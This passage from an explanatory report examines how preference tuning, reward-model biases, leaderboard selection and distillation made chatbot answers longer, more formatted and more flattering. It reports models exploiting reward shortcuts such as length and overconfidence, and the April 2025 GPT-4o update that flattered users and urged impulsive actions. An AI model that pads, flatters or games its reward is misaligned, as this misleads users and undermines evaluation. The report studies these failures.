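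Park and colleagues used this method to tune Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on the Anthropic conversations and the Reddit summaries. On average, the tuned models' answers were about twice as long as both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. Smaller values of β produced longer answers. On the conversations, the answers almost doubled in length within the first tenth of the first pass through the data, and the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at about the same point. Further training made the answers longer but didn't raise the win rate, even though GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers.

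To find the cause, the researchers calculated the implicit reward for two sets of answers. On the answers in the training data, the reward had little or no correlation with length, so checking only those answers would have missed the problem. On the tuned model's own answers, length explained 30 to 46% of the reward's variance. The training data contained few answers as long as these, so the comparisons gave the model little information about when an answer is too long. Tuning apparently extended the data's slight preference for longer answers beyond the range of lengths people had judged.

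The method itself may be a second cause. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a proof that the optimisation is sensitive to length. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its length affects how strongly it influences training. A version that reduces this sensitivity produced answers 10 to 40% shorter. The two explanations are compatible, and neither study measures how much each contributes.

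Preference tuning doesn't always double the length of answers. When Singhal and colleagues tried direct preference optimisation on their three datasets, answers grew by 64% on WebGPT, from 100 to 164 tokens, but by only 22% on Stack and 15% on RLCD.

### A few hundred comparisons can create a taste for bold type

Formatting can spread in the same way. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, started with about 71,600 comparisons and removed every one that contained the formatting they wanted to study. They then added a small number of pairs of answers that were identical except that the preferred one had bold type or a list. They trained a reward model on the mixture and tested it on 200 new pairs that also differed only in formatting.

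| Added comparisons | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

An addition of 0.7% is only about 500 comparisons, and about 100, or roughly 0.1%, were enough to make the reward model clearly favour lists. The bias was easier to create because the researchers had removed all other evidence about bold type and lists. In an ordinary collection of comparisons, some plain answers beat formatted ones, so a few hundred one-sided pairs should matter less.

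Zhang and colleagues next used a reward model with both biases to tune a version of Llama 3 8B that had been through supervised fine-tuning only. They compared PPO with two versions of direct preference optimisation. In the first, the model wrote all its answers before tuning began. In the second, it went through three rounds and wrote new answers for each. All the methods used the same total number of prompts. This is the share of answers with bold type and with lists:

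| Model | Bold | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Direct preference optimisation, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Direct preference optimisation, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% |

The share of answers with bold type grew about 70-fold over three rounds. One round on 20,000 prompts produced about as much formatting as the single-round method did on 60,000, so repeating the process mattered more than adding data. In each round, the model can start from the more formatted answers of the last one, as in the best-of-16 example. OpenAI also reported using several rounds to train the first ChatGPT.

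The researchers planted the bias in this experiment, but formatting can also increase without a planted bias. They report figures for two models that other groups tuned from the same starting point, using larger collections of ordinary comparisons. One used bold in 41.5% of its answers, more than any model in the experiment. The other used bold in only 7.9% but lists in 57.4%. The two groups used different algorithms and reward models, so it isn't clear which of these caused the difference.

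Reward models also differ much more on emojis than on bold type. Zhang and colleagues tested several on pairs of responses that were identical apart from one feature. FsfairX and Skywork-Critic both chose the version with bold type more than 95% of the time, but FsfairX chose the version with emojis only 15% of the time, compared with 97% for Skywork-Critic. If one developer tuned a model with FsfairX and another tuned the same model with Skywork-Critic, both would probably get more bold type, but only the second would get more emojis. This may be one reason why emoji use has varied so much between developers.

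### Do reward models go beyond people's tastes?

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models' preferences with people's. They tested five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattering agreement and vagueness. For each feature, they took about 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate that feature while changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each pair of answers, and the researchers took the majority's choice. They then gave the same pairs to four open reward models, all trained on Skywork, a popular collection of comparisons.

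On average, these features correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. People slightly disfavoured the exaggerated answers, while the reward models favoured them. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times as predictive for the models, which understates the difference because it ignores the opposite signs. Across all the features, the preference models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

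Features varied widely around that average. Reward models disagreed with people most often on jargon and vagueness, in more than half of cases. In a sample of the Skywork data, people had preferred the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer in the pair contained any. That slight preference may have been enough to teach the reward models a strong one, much as WebGPT's slight preference for length did.

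For lists, the reward models largely agreed with people. They favoured the list version in 89.5% of pairs, people usually favoured it too, and the disagreement was only 12.6%. A reward model that correctly predicts people's taste for lists can still lead to overuse because, as explained earlier, reward is highest when the assistant uses the popular format nearly every time. Picking a list over a paragraph in one comparison also doesn't show whether someone wants lists in every reply.

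Reward models favoured flattery no more than people did, and if anything slightly less. The study's LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the flattering version about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people. Developers can use such models in place of human annotators, and this result suggests that doing so could make an assistant more effusive than people want.

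The exaggerated answers limit how far these results apply. The study's example of length turns a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise into a string of phrases such as "muscular fortification through resistance training". People disliked such writing, but the arena votes show that they often prefer longer answers. The experiment does show that reward models are worse than people at distinguishing useful length from padding.

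A preference learned this way can also spread to requests where nobody wants a long answer. Borisov and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Chiang and Lee gave models arithmetic questions whose answers were already in the text. Models trained on human feedback still wrote out long calculations and sometimes introduced errors. GPT-4, acting as the judge, tended to prefer the long answers even when they were wrong and the short ones were right.

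### Models from 2025 and 2026

Most of these experiments used small models from 2023 and 2024, but newer ones have the same weakness. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode switched off. On a set of difficult prompts called Arena-Hard-Auto, its answers grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. The algorithm was GRPO, which now often replaces PPO. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each one relative to the others:

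$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R}$$

Here *R_i* is the reward for one answer, and μ_R and σ_R are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If all the answers are about equally good, σ_R is small, and dividing by it magnifies the remaining differences in reward. If the reward model scores longer answers higher, some of those differences will come from length. The same problem arose in the best-of-16 example when quality hardly varied.

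The answers could improve without getting longer. With a reward that Li and colleagues adjusted for length, the same model's answers stayed at 1,178 tokens, while its test score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

Recent reward models still tend to give longer answers higher scores. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) compared several, including some designed to ignore length, and the lowest correlation between length and score was 0.468. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.37 even where the training was meant to leave no length bias. These correlations don't prove a bias, because the longer answers in a test may also be better. But with correlations this high, training a chat model to maximise the reward score could easily make its answers longer.

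If a developer penalises length, tuning may exploit another bias in the reward model instead. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tuned a small Llama model with a reward model from the recent Skywork-Reward-V2 series and subtracted a penalty for every token. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open factual questions correctly, though its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Tuning without the penalty had left confidence and accuracy unchanged. Length is therefore only one of several shortcuts to a high reward, and shorter answers don't show that the reward model now measures quality.

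No one outside the companies can repeat these experiments on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because the developers don't publish their comparisons or reward models. OpenAI's 2022 statement is unusually direct evidence, but it concerns the first ChatGPT, whose answers to simple questions were short by later standards. The statement can't by itself explain why OpenAI's answers grew so much a year later, with GPT-4 Turbo. Either something about the comparisons, the reward model or the strength of the optimisation changed, or the growth had another cause.

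### Where tuning did not lengthen answers

Preference tuning can also shorten answers. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack comparisons by length, the reward model still identified the preferred answer 61.9% of the time, so it had learned something other than length. PPO with this reward model cut the average answer from 203 to 148 tokens. In 57% of comparisons, the simulated judges preferred these answers to those from ordinary PPO, which averaged 257 tokens. This is a strong result because such judges usually favour longer answers. On RLCD, however, answers still grew from 59 tokens before tuning to 82 after tuning with balanced data, and the judges preferred those from ordinary PPO.

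The effect on length also depends on what the annotators are judging. Singhal and colleagues trained another reward model on comparisons in which people had chosen the less harmful answer. Its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, probably because a brief refusal is often the safest reply. PPO with this reward did not lengthen the answers, but the outputs eventually began to look strange, which the researchers took as a sign that this reward also had shallow shortcuts.

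## Did developers tune their models' style for leaderboards and user ratings?

Meta tuned the style of one version of Llama 4 Maverick for the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. It entered this chatty, heavily formatted version in spring 2025 and released a different one to the public. OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and in April 2025 it withdrew an update that flattered users. The evidence about other developers is circumstantial. Several tested unreleased models on the leaderboard, but it isn't known whether they picked or trained those models for their style.

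### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which anyone could download, on 5 April 2025. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a leaderboard score of 1417, enough for second place. It attributed the score to "an experimental chat version" but didn't mention that this was a different model from the one released. According to The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, Meta's materials described the experimental version as "optimized for conversationality".

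Testers soon noticed that the Maverick they had downloaded behaved differently from the experimental version on the leaderboard. On 8 April the leaderboard's operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, with the prompts, answers and votes. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), they wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They also changed their policy and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd by 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

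Meta didn't deny that it had customised the model. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the company replied that it experiments with all kinds of versions and had optimised this one for chat. The article adds that the leaderboard's rules did not forbid customised versions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, firmly denied a separate accusation that the company had trained on test sets.

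A few weeks later, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in a podcast interview quoted by Willison that it was "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top". He added that the released version had no such tuning. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*.

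The published battles let outsiders compare the two versions. Findeis and colleagues gave the released model the same prompts and had their LLM judge compare its answers with the experimental version's. The table gives the experimental version's strength, or winning margin, on the traits that differed most:

| Trait | Experimental version against released version |
|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 |
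| More bold and italics | 0.96 |
| More enthusiastic | 0.95 |
| Engages more actively with the user | 0.95 |
| More personal pronouns | 0.94 |
| Follows the requested format more strictly | −0.14 |
| More formal | −0.37 |
| More concise | −0.75 |

The judge's errors are unlikely to matter much with differences this large. The −0.14 is small by comparison, but it suggests that the chattier style had a drawback, since the experimental version was somewhat worse at following users' formatting requests.

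The fall from 2nd to 32nd is an unreliable measure of style's effect. When the leaderboard adjusted for length and markdown, the experimental version dropped only to 5th. That adjustment may have removed too little, because it applies voters' average taste and, at that time, left out tone. Meta's announcement doesn't explain how the experimental version's training differed, so that version may also have given better answers. Ranks exaggerate the gap too, since many models had nearly equal scores.

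The case shows that a developer tuned a model for leaderboard voters, which made its answers long, enthusiastic and full of bold type, but not that this tuning changed the answers people got from the released model. If Zuckerberg's account is right, Meta kept the tuning out of that model altogether. The YapBench results fit his account, as the released Llama 4 models had only slightly more excess length than Llama 3.3.

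### Choosing among private versions

Meta had tried many other versions first. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted the unreleased models that developers tested in the Arena between January and March 2025. Meta had 27, plus another 16 on a separate leaderboard for questions about images, and Google had 10. Developers did not have to publish the scores of versions they didn't release. Researchers at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, led the study.

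Developers were already testing models privately on the leaderboard by autumn 2024. In Latent Space's *In the Arena*, an interview from that autumn, the hosts asked Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, who helped run the leaderboard, about a common suspicion that labs test about five anonymous models and release the one with the highest score. Angelopoulos and Chiang defended private testing as a service to developers, who also need a good way to evaluate their models. They acknowledged that the winner is usually a little lucky, but expected the effect to be small with five models and to fade as new votes came in.

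The Cohere researchers tested how much luck affected scores by submitting two identical copies of one of their models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers then submitted two different candidates for the final version of a larger model. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the error margins of the identical copies overlap. They do, but the complaint is that a developer can keep the luckier score, and overlapping margins don't prevent that. LMArena's objection to the study's simulation is stronger, because the size of the simulated advantage depends on how widely the researchers assumed the versions' scores to vary. The study also gives inconsistent figures for that advantage, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place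 and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena estimates the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero with further votes.

For default style, luck matters less than lasting differences between the versions. Suppose a developer tests 27 versions that are equally good in substance. Their styles make their true ratings vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, a figure chosen only for illustration. The limited number of votes adds random error with a standard deviation of 11 points, which is roughly what the error margins for Cohere's identical copies imply. The highest of 27 normal draws lies about two standard deviations above the mean, so the winning version's measured lead over the average version is about

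$$2.0 \times \sqrt{20^2 + 11^2} \approx 46 \text{ points}$$

Style accounts for 20² / (20² + 11²), or 77%, of these points, which is 35 points. The other 11 are luck. New votes will remove the points due to luck but not those due to style, because new voters share the old ones' taste. This is the same best-of-16 calculation as in preference tuning, except that the choice is among models instead of answers, and the public does the scoring instead of a reward model.

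LMArena considers this kind of selection a benefit because it helps developers find their best models. Voters may prefer a version because it explains a step more clearly, which is an improvement, but they may also prefer one because it is longer. Until May 2025, the leaderboard's default ranking did not adjust for length. When asked in the interview why they hadn't made the adjusted ranking the default, LMArena's leaders replied that doing so would impose their own opinion on the community.

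The operators' first reply to the study disappointed Willison. They stressed that they publish scores only for models that developers release, which he thought missed the incentive that private testing creates. A developer who can test dozens of versions and hide all but the best has a strong reason to optimize for the score itself. The reply also fits poorly with the Maverick case, in which the leaderboard had published a score for a version that nobody could download.

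The counts of private models don't show how the versions differed or whether a developer chose the final one for its Arena score. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a company late in development often has several candidates with similar overall results but different strengths, and it may choose the one with a clear lead in the Arena. A leaderboard could therefore influence a model's default style even if the developer never trained on its votes.

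Google and OpenAI at least seem to have cared about first place. An experimental Gemini model reached the top of the leaderboard on 14 November 2024, a new version of GPT-4o replaced it on 20 November, and another Gemini model retook the lead a day later. A week is too short to develop a new model, so the researchers conclude that Google was probably testing several versions at once. They infer this from the dates, which don't show whether those versions differed in length or tone.

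### Training on the Arena's prompts and votes

A developer can also use the leaderboard's data for training. When a visitor's question goes to a model through its developer's API, the developer can keep the question. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the Arena's data this way and Google 19.2%. To learn which answers people like, a developer also needs the votes. The leaderboard has released some of these publicly and shares some with developers on request.

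The researchers tested what such data is worth by fine-tuning a Cohere base model with 7 billion parameters three times. Only the share of training examples from the Arena changed. They compared the results on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the Arena, with GPT-4o choosing between each model's answer and one from Llama 3.1 8B. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge:

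| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly. The researchers regard this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model got better at one kind of test but not in general. LMArena replies that the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters because Arena-Hard, unlike the Arena, uses fixed prompts and a language model as the judge.

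Style may explain part of the gain, because the model also learned the style of the Arena answers, and length and layout can raise scores from an LLM judge but not scores on a multiple-choice test. But training on questions like those in the test could produce the same pattern by making the answers more useful. Separating these explanations would require comparing answers of similar length and formatting.

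The experiment also shows only what a developer could do. The researchers think companies are probably using their Arena data, given how much a high rank is worth, but they have no direct evidence. Companies could also use the data indirectly, such as by giving more weight to training examples that resemble the Arena's questions. That would fit a model more to the Arena's subjects than to its voters' taste in formatting.

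### Plainer models further down the ranking

Not every developer matched its models' style to the voters' taste. In the interview where he described tuning Maverick, Zuckerberg called Claude 3.7 Sonnet "a great model" that was "not near the top". The Decoder noted that in April 2025 both it and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked below Qwen 2.5, an older model from Alibaba. Claude 3.7's plain style must have lost it some votes, since the model rose in the ranking when Chen and colleagues adjusted for style and tone.

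Anthropic evidently released these models with shorter, less formatted answers than voters would have liked. The heavier formatting of its later models would have appealed to voters, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic was aiming for votes, since it could also have come from ordinary preference tuning or a product decision.

A model with a plain style doesn't necessarily rank low. According to Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model*, the released Maverick placed behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model that uses little formatting. Models can also rank high for reasons other than style. In the Latent Space interview, Angelopoulos recalled that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, "crushed the benchmark" with a large lead. He attributed the lead to o1 being clearly better at certain tasks. Its biggest gains were in mathematics and technical questions.

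Zuckerberg concluded that Meta should pay less attention to such rankings, which he thought were easy to game and skewed towards questions that ordinary users don't ask. Meta would instead rely on what users of its own products said they wanted and what they actually chose, their "revealed preferences". This avoids the leaderboard's unusual questions and voters but can still reward whatever pleases people at first sight, a problem OpenAI ran into the same month.

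### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. By 27 April the company could see that the model was behaving badly. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and the next day it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It published a short explanation on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May.

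OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes a GPT‑4o update as an attempt to make the model's default personality "more intuitive and effective". The company had given too much weight to short-term feedback, and the model's answers became "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that, besides flattering users, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The episode is only partly a case of style drift, because the model's advice changed as well as its tone.

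According to the longer account, OpenAI trains the model by scoring its answers with several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

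A small example shows how a change of weights can do this. OpenAI hasn't published its formula, but the simplest way to combine signals is a weighted sum:

$$R = w_1 r_{\text{primary}} + w_2 r_{\text{thumbs}}$$

Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 lower than a plain one, while the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores it 0.5 higher. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, flattery changes the total reward by −0.27 + 0.05 = −0.22. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the change is −0.18 + 0.20 = +0.02. Suppose also that the model starts out equally likely to write either answer, and that β is 0.05. By the formula given earlier for the tuned model, this change in weights alone would raise the share of flattering answers from about 1% to 60%.

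It is uncertain how much the ratings contributed to the failure. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and describes the user feedback only as "likely amplifying" the shift. It reports no test in which it retrained the model without the new signal. It also gives no figures for how often the model complimented users or how long its answers were, before and after the update.

User ratings also influenced the decision to launch. Before a release, OpenAI gives the new model to a small share of users and compares their thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers and product use. These tests suggested that people liked the update. The company's automatic evaluations also looked good, though none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, and some worried about the change in its tone and style. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the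 positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong decision.

OpenAI trained on ratings from ChatGPT's own users and decided to launch based on a trial with those users. Neither account mentions Chatbot Arena as a cause. A company that trained on user ratings could have made the same mistake without ever entering a leaderboard.

The two kinds of feedback also measure different things. An arena voter compares two answers, often to a test question, and can see when one of them contains no praise. A ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs-up usually sees only one answer, which may concern their own plans or troubles. OpenAI noted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Users probably welcome agreement more on personal matters than on arithmetic, which may be why ChatGPT's ratings favoured flattery while Liu's analysis of arena votes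 found no detectable reward for it.

The leaderboard could still have influenced other versions of GPT-4o. By the time of the April update, OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, and some versions competed for first place in the Arena. The company has explained its reasons only for the April one, and those reasons concern its own users.

Arena votes and thumbs ratings share the weakness of recording people's reactions moments after they read an answer. A user may enjoy being praised at first and tire of it later, but the early ratings will already be in the training data. In its first account, OpenAI blamed its failure to consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, and it planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

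## How did GPT-4's style pass into open models?

Many open models took their style from ChatGPT and GPT-4. Some trained on those models' answers, others on answers that GPT-4 had scored highly, and many on both. Both methods are forms of distillation, in which one model (the student) learns from the outputs of another (the teacher). Students copy a teacher's style quickly and almost completely, even when they gain little of its knowledge. Distillation can therefore explain why open models came to sound alike, but not why GPT-4's own successor wrote longer answers, or why some open models were writing more than twice as much as GPT-4 before that successor appeared.

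### Training on ChatGPT's answers

In 2023, Stanford researchers released Alpaca, an early example of an open model trained on an OpenAI model's answers. They fine-tuned Meta's first Llama model on 52,002 instructions with answers from davinci-003, which is older than GPT-4. Another group then had GPT-4 answer the same instructions to create the GPT4-Alpaca dataset. LMSYS trained Vicuna, released in March 2023, on real conversations, mostly with ChatGPT, that people had posted on the website ShareGPT.

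Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, compared twelve such datasets, some written by models and some by people. These are the average answer lengths in five of them, presumably in tokens:

| Dataset | Source of the answers | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | davinci-003 | 64.6 |
| Dolly | People | 91.3 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 161.8 |
| Open Assistant | People | 212.5 |
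| ShareGPT | Various models | 357.8 |

GPT-4's answers to Alpaca's instructions were 2.5 times as long as davinci-003's, so changing the teacher model alone gave student models much longer examples. ShareGPT's answers were longer still. People probably shared the conversations that impressed them, which may have favoured long answers. Open Assistant's volunteers also wrote longer answers than GPT-4 did for GPT4-Alpaca, so long examples could come from people as well as models.

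Models trained on datasets with longer answers also did better on the tests that developers used. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same 13-billion-parameter Llama on each dataset and had GPT-4 compare the results with davinci-003's answers. The model trained on Alpaca won 21.9% of comparisons, compared with 63.1% for GPT4-Alpaca and 70.5% for ShareGPT. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, they scored 45.0, 46.9 and 49.3 respectively. Across all the datasets, the win rate correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens in a model's answers.

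Human raters didn't always agree with GPT-4. It gave a higher win rate to a 7-billion-parameter model trained partly on GPT answers than to a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on human-written ones, but the raters found the larger model's answers acceptable more often.

By late 2023, developers of open models were combining many of these collections. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists the sources for Tülu 2, a family of models built on Llama 2. About 65% of the examples came wholly or partly from other language models, and ShareGPT alone supplied about a third. The researchers removed examples that mentioned GPT-4, Claude or Open Assistant so that Tülu would not give the wrong name for itself or its developer. This filter did not change the length or layout of the remaining answers.

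A model trained on another model's answers can also pick up its small verbal habits. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) first fine-tuned a model on all of UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million conversations generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model tended to open answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car, so they filtered out such responses and kept about 200,000 conversations.

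### Copying the style without the knowledge

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, measured how much of ChatGPT a student picks up. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of Llama on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, mostly from ShareGPT. They then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. Because ChatGPT doesn't answer the same way every time, they also compared it with a second set of its own answers, which gives a rough upper limit:

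| Measure | Llama before imitation | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | ChatGPT against itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Adds a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with ChatGPT's answer length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

Imitation closed 97% of the gap between Llama and the upper limit for lists ((81 − 13) / (83 − 13)) and 94% for length. The smallest amount of data in the table was enough to imitate the authoritative tone.

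Imitation did not improve the models' factual ability. On Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, the 7-billion-parameter Llama's score fell from 17 to 10 after imitation training and the 13-billion-parameter model's fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. Style may explain part of this fall, because the test requires an exact match with a short reference answer and the models had learned to write long ones. But their scores on tests of general knowledge and programming didn't improve either.

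Narrower imitation worked better. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the same models on about 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs generated by ChatGPT, scores on Natural Questions rose to 22 and 27. Some of that gain may come from learning the expected format.

The student models' answers misled human raters at first, and the researchers write that they too were initially surprised by the quality. About 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model wrote them, and rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. In one printed example, both models explained how one reinforcement learning method improves on another. Both gave an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary that began with "Overall", but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the student's was completely wrong. A rater who didn't know the subject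 could judge the answers by little except their presentation.

### Training on GPT-4's choices

In the other form of distillation, GPT-4 replaces the human annotators in preference tuning. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known collection of GPT-4's judgements. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answered each of its 63,967 prompts. GPT-4 read all four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

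The answers averaged 305 tokens, compared with 95 in Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons of helpfulness. Cui and colleagues worried that GPT-4's scores might link a style with quality, so they included models of different sizes from the same family to make similar writing appear in both good and bad answers. This should help with habits that a whole family shares, but less with length if the larger and better models in a family also write more.

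GPT-4's style could also enter this collection directly, because GPT-4 was one of the 17 models. It answered about 4 in 17 prompts, or 24%. The chance that a prompt had an answer from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo or both was

$$1 - \frac{\binom{15}{4}}{\binom{17}{4}} = 1 - \frac{13 \times 12}{17 \times 16} \approx 43\%$$

The pool also included Alpaca, Vicuna and several other models trained on OpenAI outputs. When GPT-4 preferred one of their answers, a model trained on that choice would learn both from GPT-4's preferences and from writing that imitated OpenAI outputs.

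Tunstall and colleagues used UltraFeedback to make Zephyr, a small chat model, without any new human annotation. They first fine-tuned Mistral 7B on the filtered UltraChat conversations. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they then paired the answer GPT-4 had scored highest on average with one of the other three, chosen at random, and used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the model to prefer the top-scored answer.

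Ivison and colleagues used the same recipe for the preference stage of Tülu 2. Their average answer lengths on AlpacaEval, which must be in characters, show how much that stage added:

| Tülu 2 model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO on GPT-4's choices | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1,248 | 1,437 | +15% |
| 13B | 1,034 | 1,414 | +37% |
| 70B | 1,011 | 1,414 | +40% |

After supervised fine-tuning alone, the two larger models wrote slightly less than GPT-4's June 2023 snapshot, which averaged 1,090 characters. After DPO, all three wrote about 30% more than that snapshot. Since LLM judges tend to favour longer answers and DPO can lengthen answers by itself, it is unclear how much of the increase came from GPT-4's own preferences. A fair test would tune the same model on human choices between the same answers.

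The 70B model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 86.6% to 95.1%, while its MMLU score hardly changed (67.3 to 67.8) and its score on school mathematics fell slightly. GPT-4 supplied the preferences used to train the model and also judged AlpacaEval. The higher win rate may reflect better answers, but it would also rise if the model had only learned to produce answers that GPT-4 rates highly.

### Recognising a model by its style

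If a model trained on another model's answers picks up its style, a classifier should be able to detect the resemblance. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier that could often recognise five assistants from their markdown alone. Another, trained on complete answers, identified the assistant correctly 97.1% of the time.

The researchers then changed the answers to find out what the classifier relied on, training it afresh on each altered version:

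| Version of the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Without punctuation or markdown | 95.1% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Paraphrased by GPT-4o mini | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Much of a model's style evidently lies in its choice of words. GPT-4o favoured "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". But the classifier still did well after paraphrasing and translation had replaced most of the wording, so the models' answers must also differ in what they mention and how much detail they give. The classifier identified the model more than half the time even from a summary. The styles could still be similar, because a classifier with 10,000 examples from each model can learn to use small but consistent differences, including ones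 that a reader would miss.

Two further experiments give the clearest evidence that style passes from teacher to student. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same UltraChat conversations, and the classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They also fine-tuned two copies of one base model, Qwen2.5 7B, one on answers from Llama and the other on answers from Gemma. The classifier could tell these copies apart 98.9% of the time.

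It is much harder to infer from a model's answers which other model it learned from. To try this, Sun and colleagues added Phi-4, an open Microsoft model trained on a large amount of synthetic data. They trained the classifier on five of the six models at a time, then recorded which of the five it attributed the left-out model's answers to. It attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT (here GPT-4o), and most of Phi-4's to ChatGPT or DeepSeek.

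These results fit the suspicion that Grok-2 and Phi-4 learned from OpenAI's models, but they don't prove it. The classifier had to name one of the five models, so it would pick the most similar one even if none was very similar. It also tended to attribute Claude's answers to ChatGPT, although the two formatted their answers very differently. The test also doesn't show which model learned from which. The classifier attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's own answers to Phi-4, but GPT-4o can't have learned from Phi-4, which came out months later.

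### Newer open models

The evidence about open models from 2025 and 2026 is much weaker. No published study appears to have repeated these tests on them with a range of possible teacher models. The existing measurements cover length and tone, which can't establish where a style came from.

Two recent Chinese open models, GLM-4.7 and the September 2025 version of Kimi K2, have average scores close to GPT-4's on YapBench. Borisov and colleagues give 44.7 characters for Kimi K2. But the three models differ in which prompts draw the most excess text. On requests for a command, GPT-4's median excess was 81.5 characters, Kimi's 14.5 and GLM's 2. On vague prompts the order was reversed, with 44 for GPT-4, 81 for Kimi and 138.5 for GLM. A model that had closely copied GPT-4 should have added text on the same kinds of prompts.

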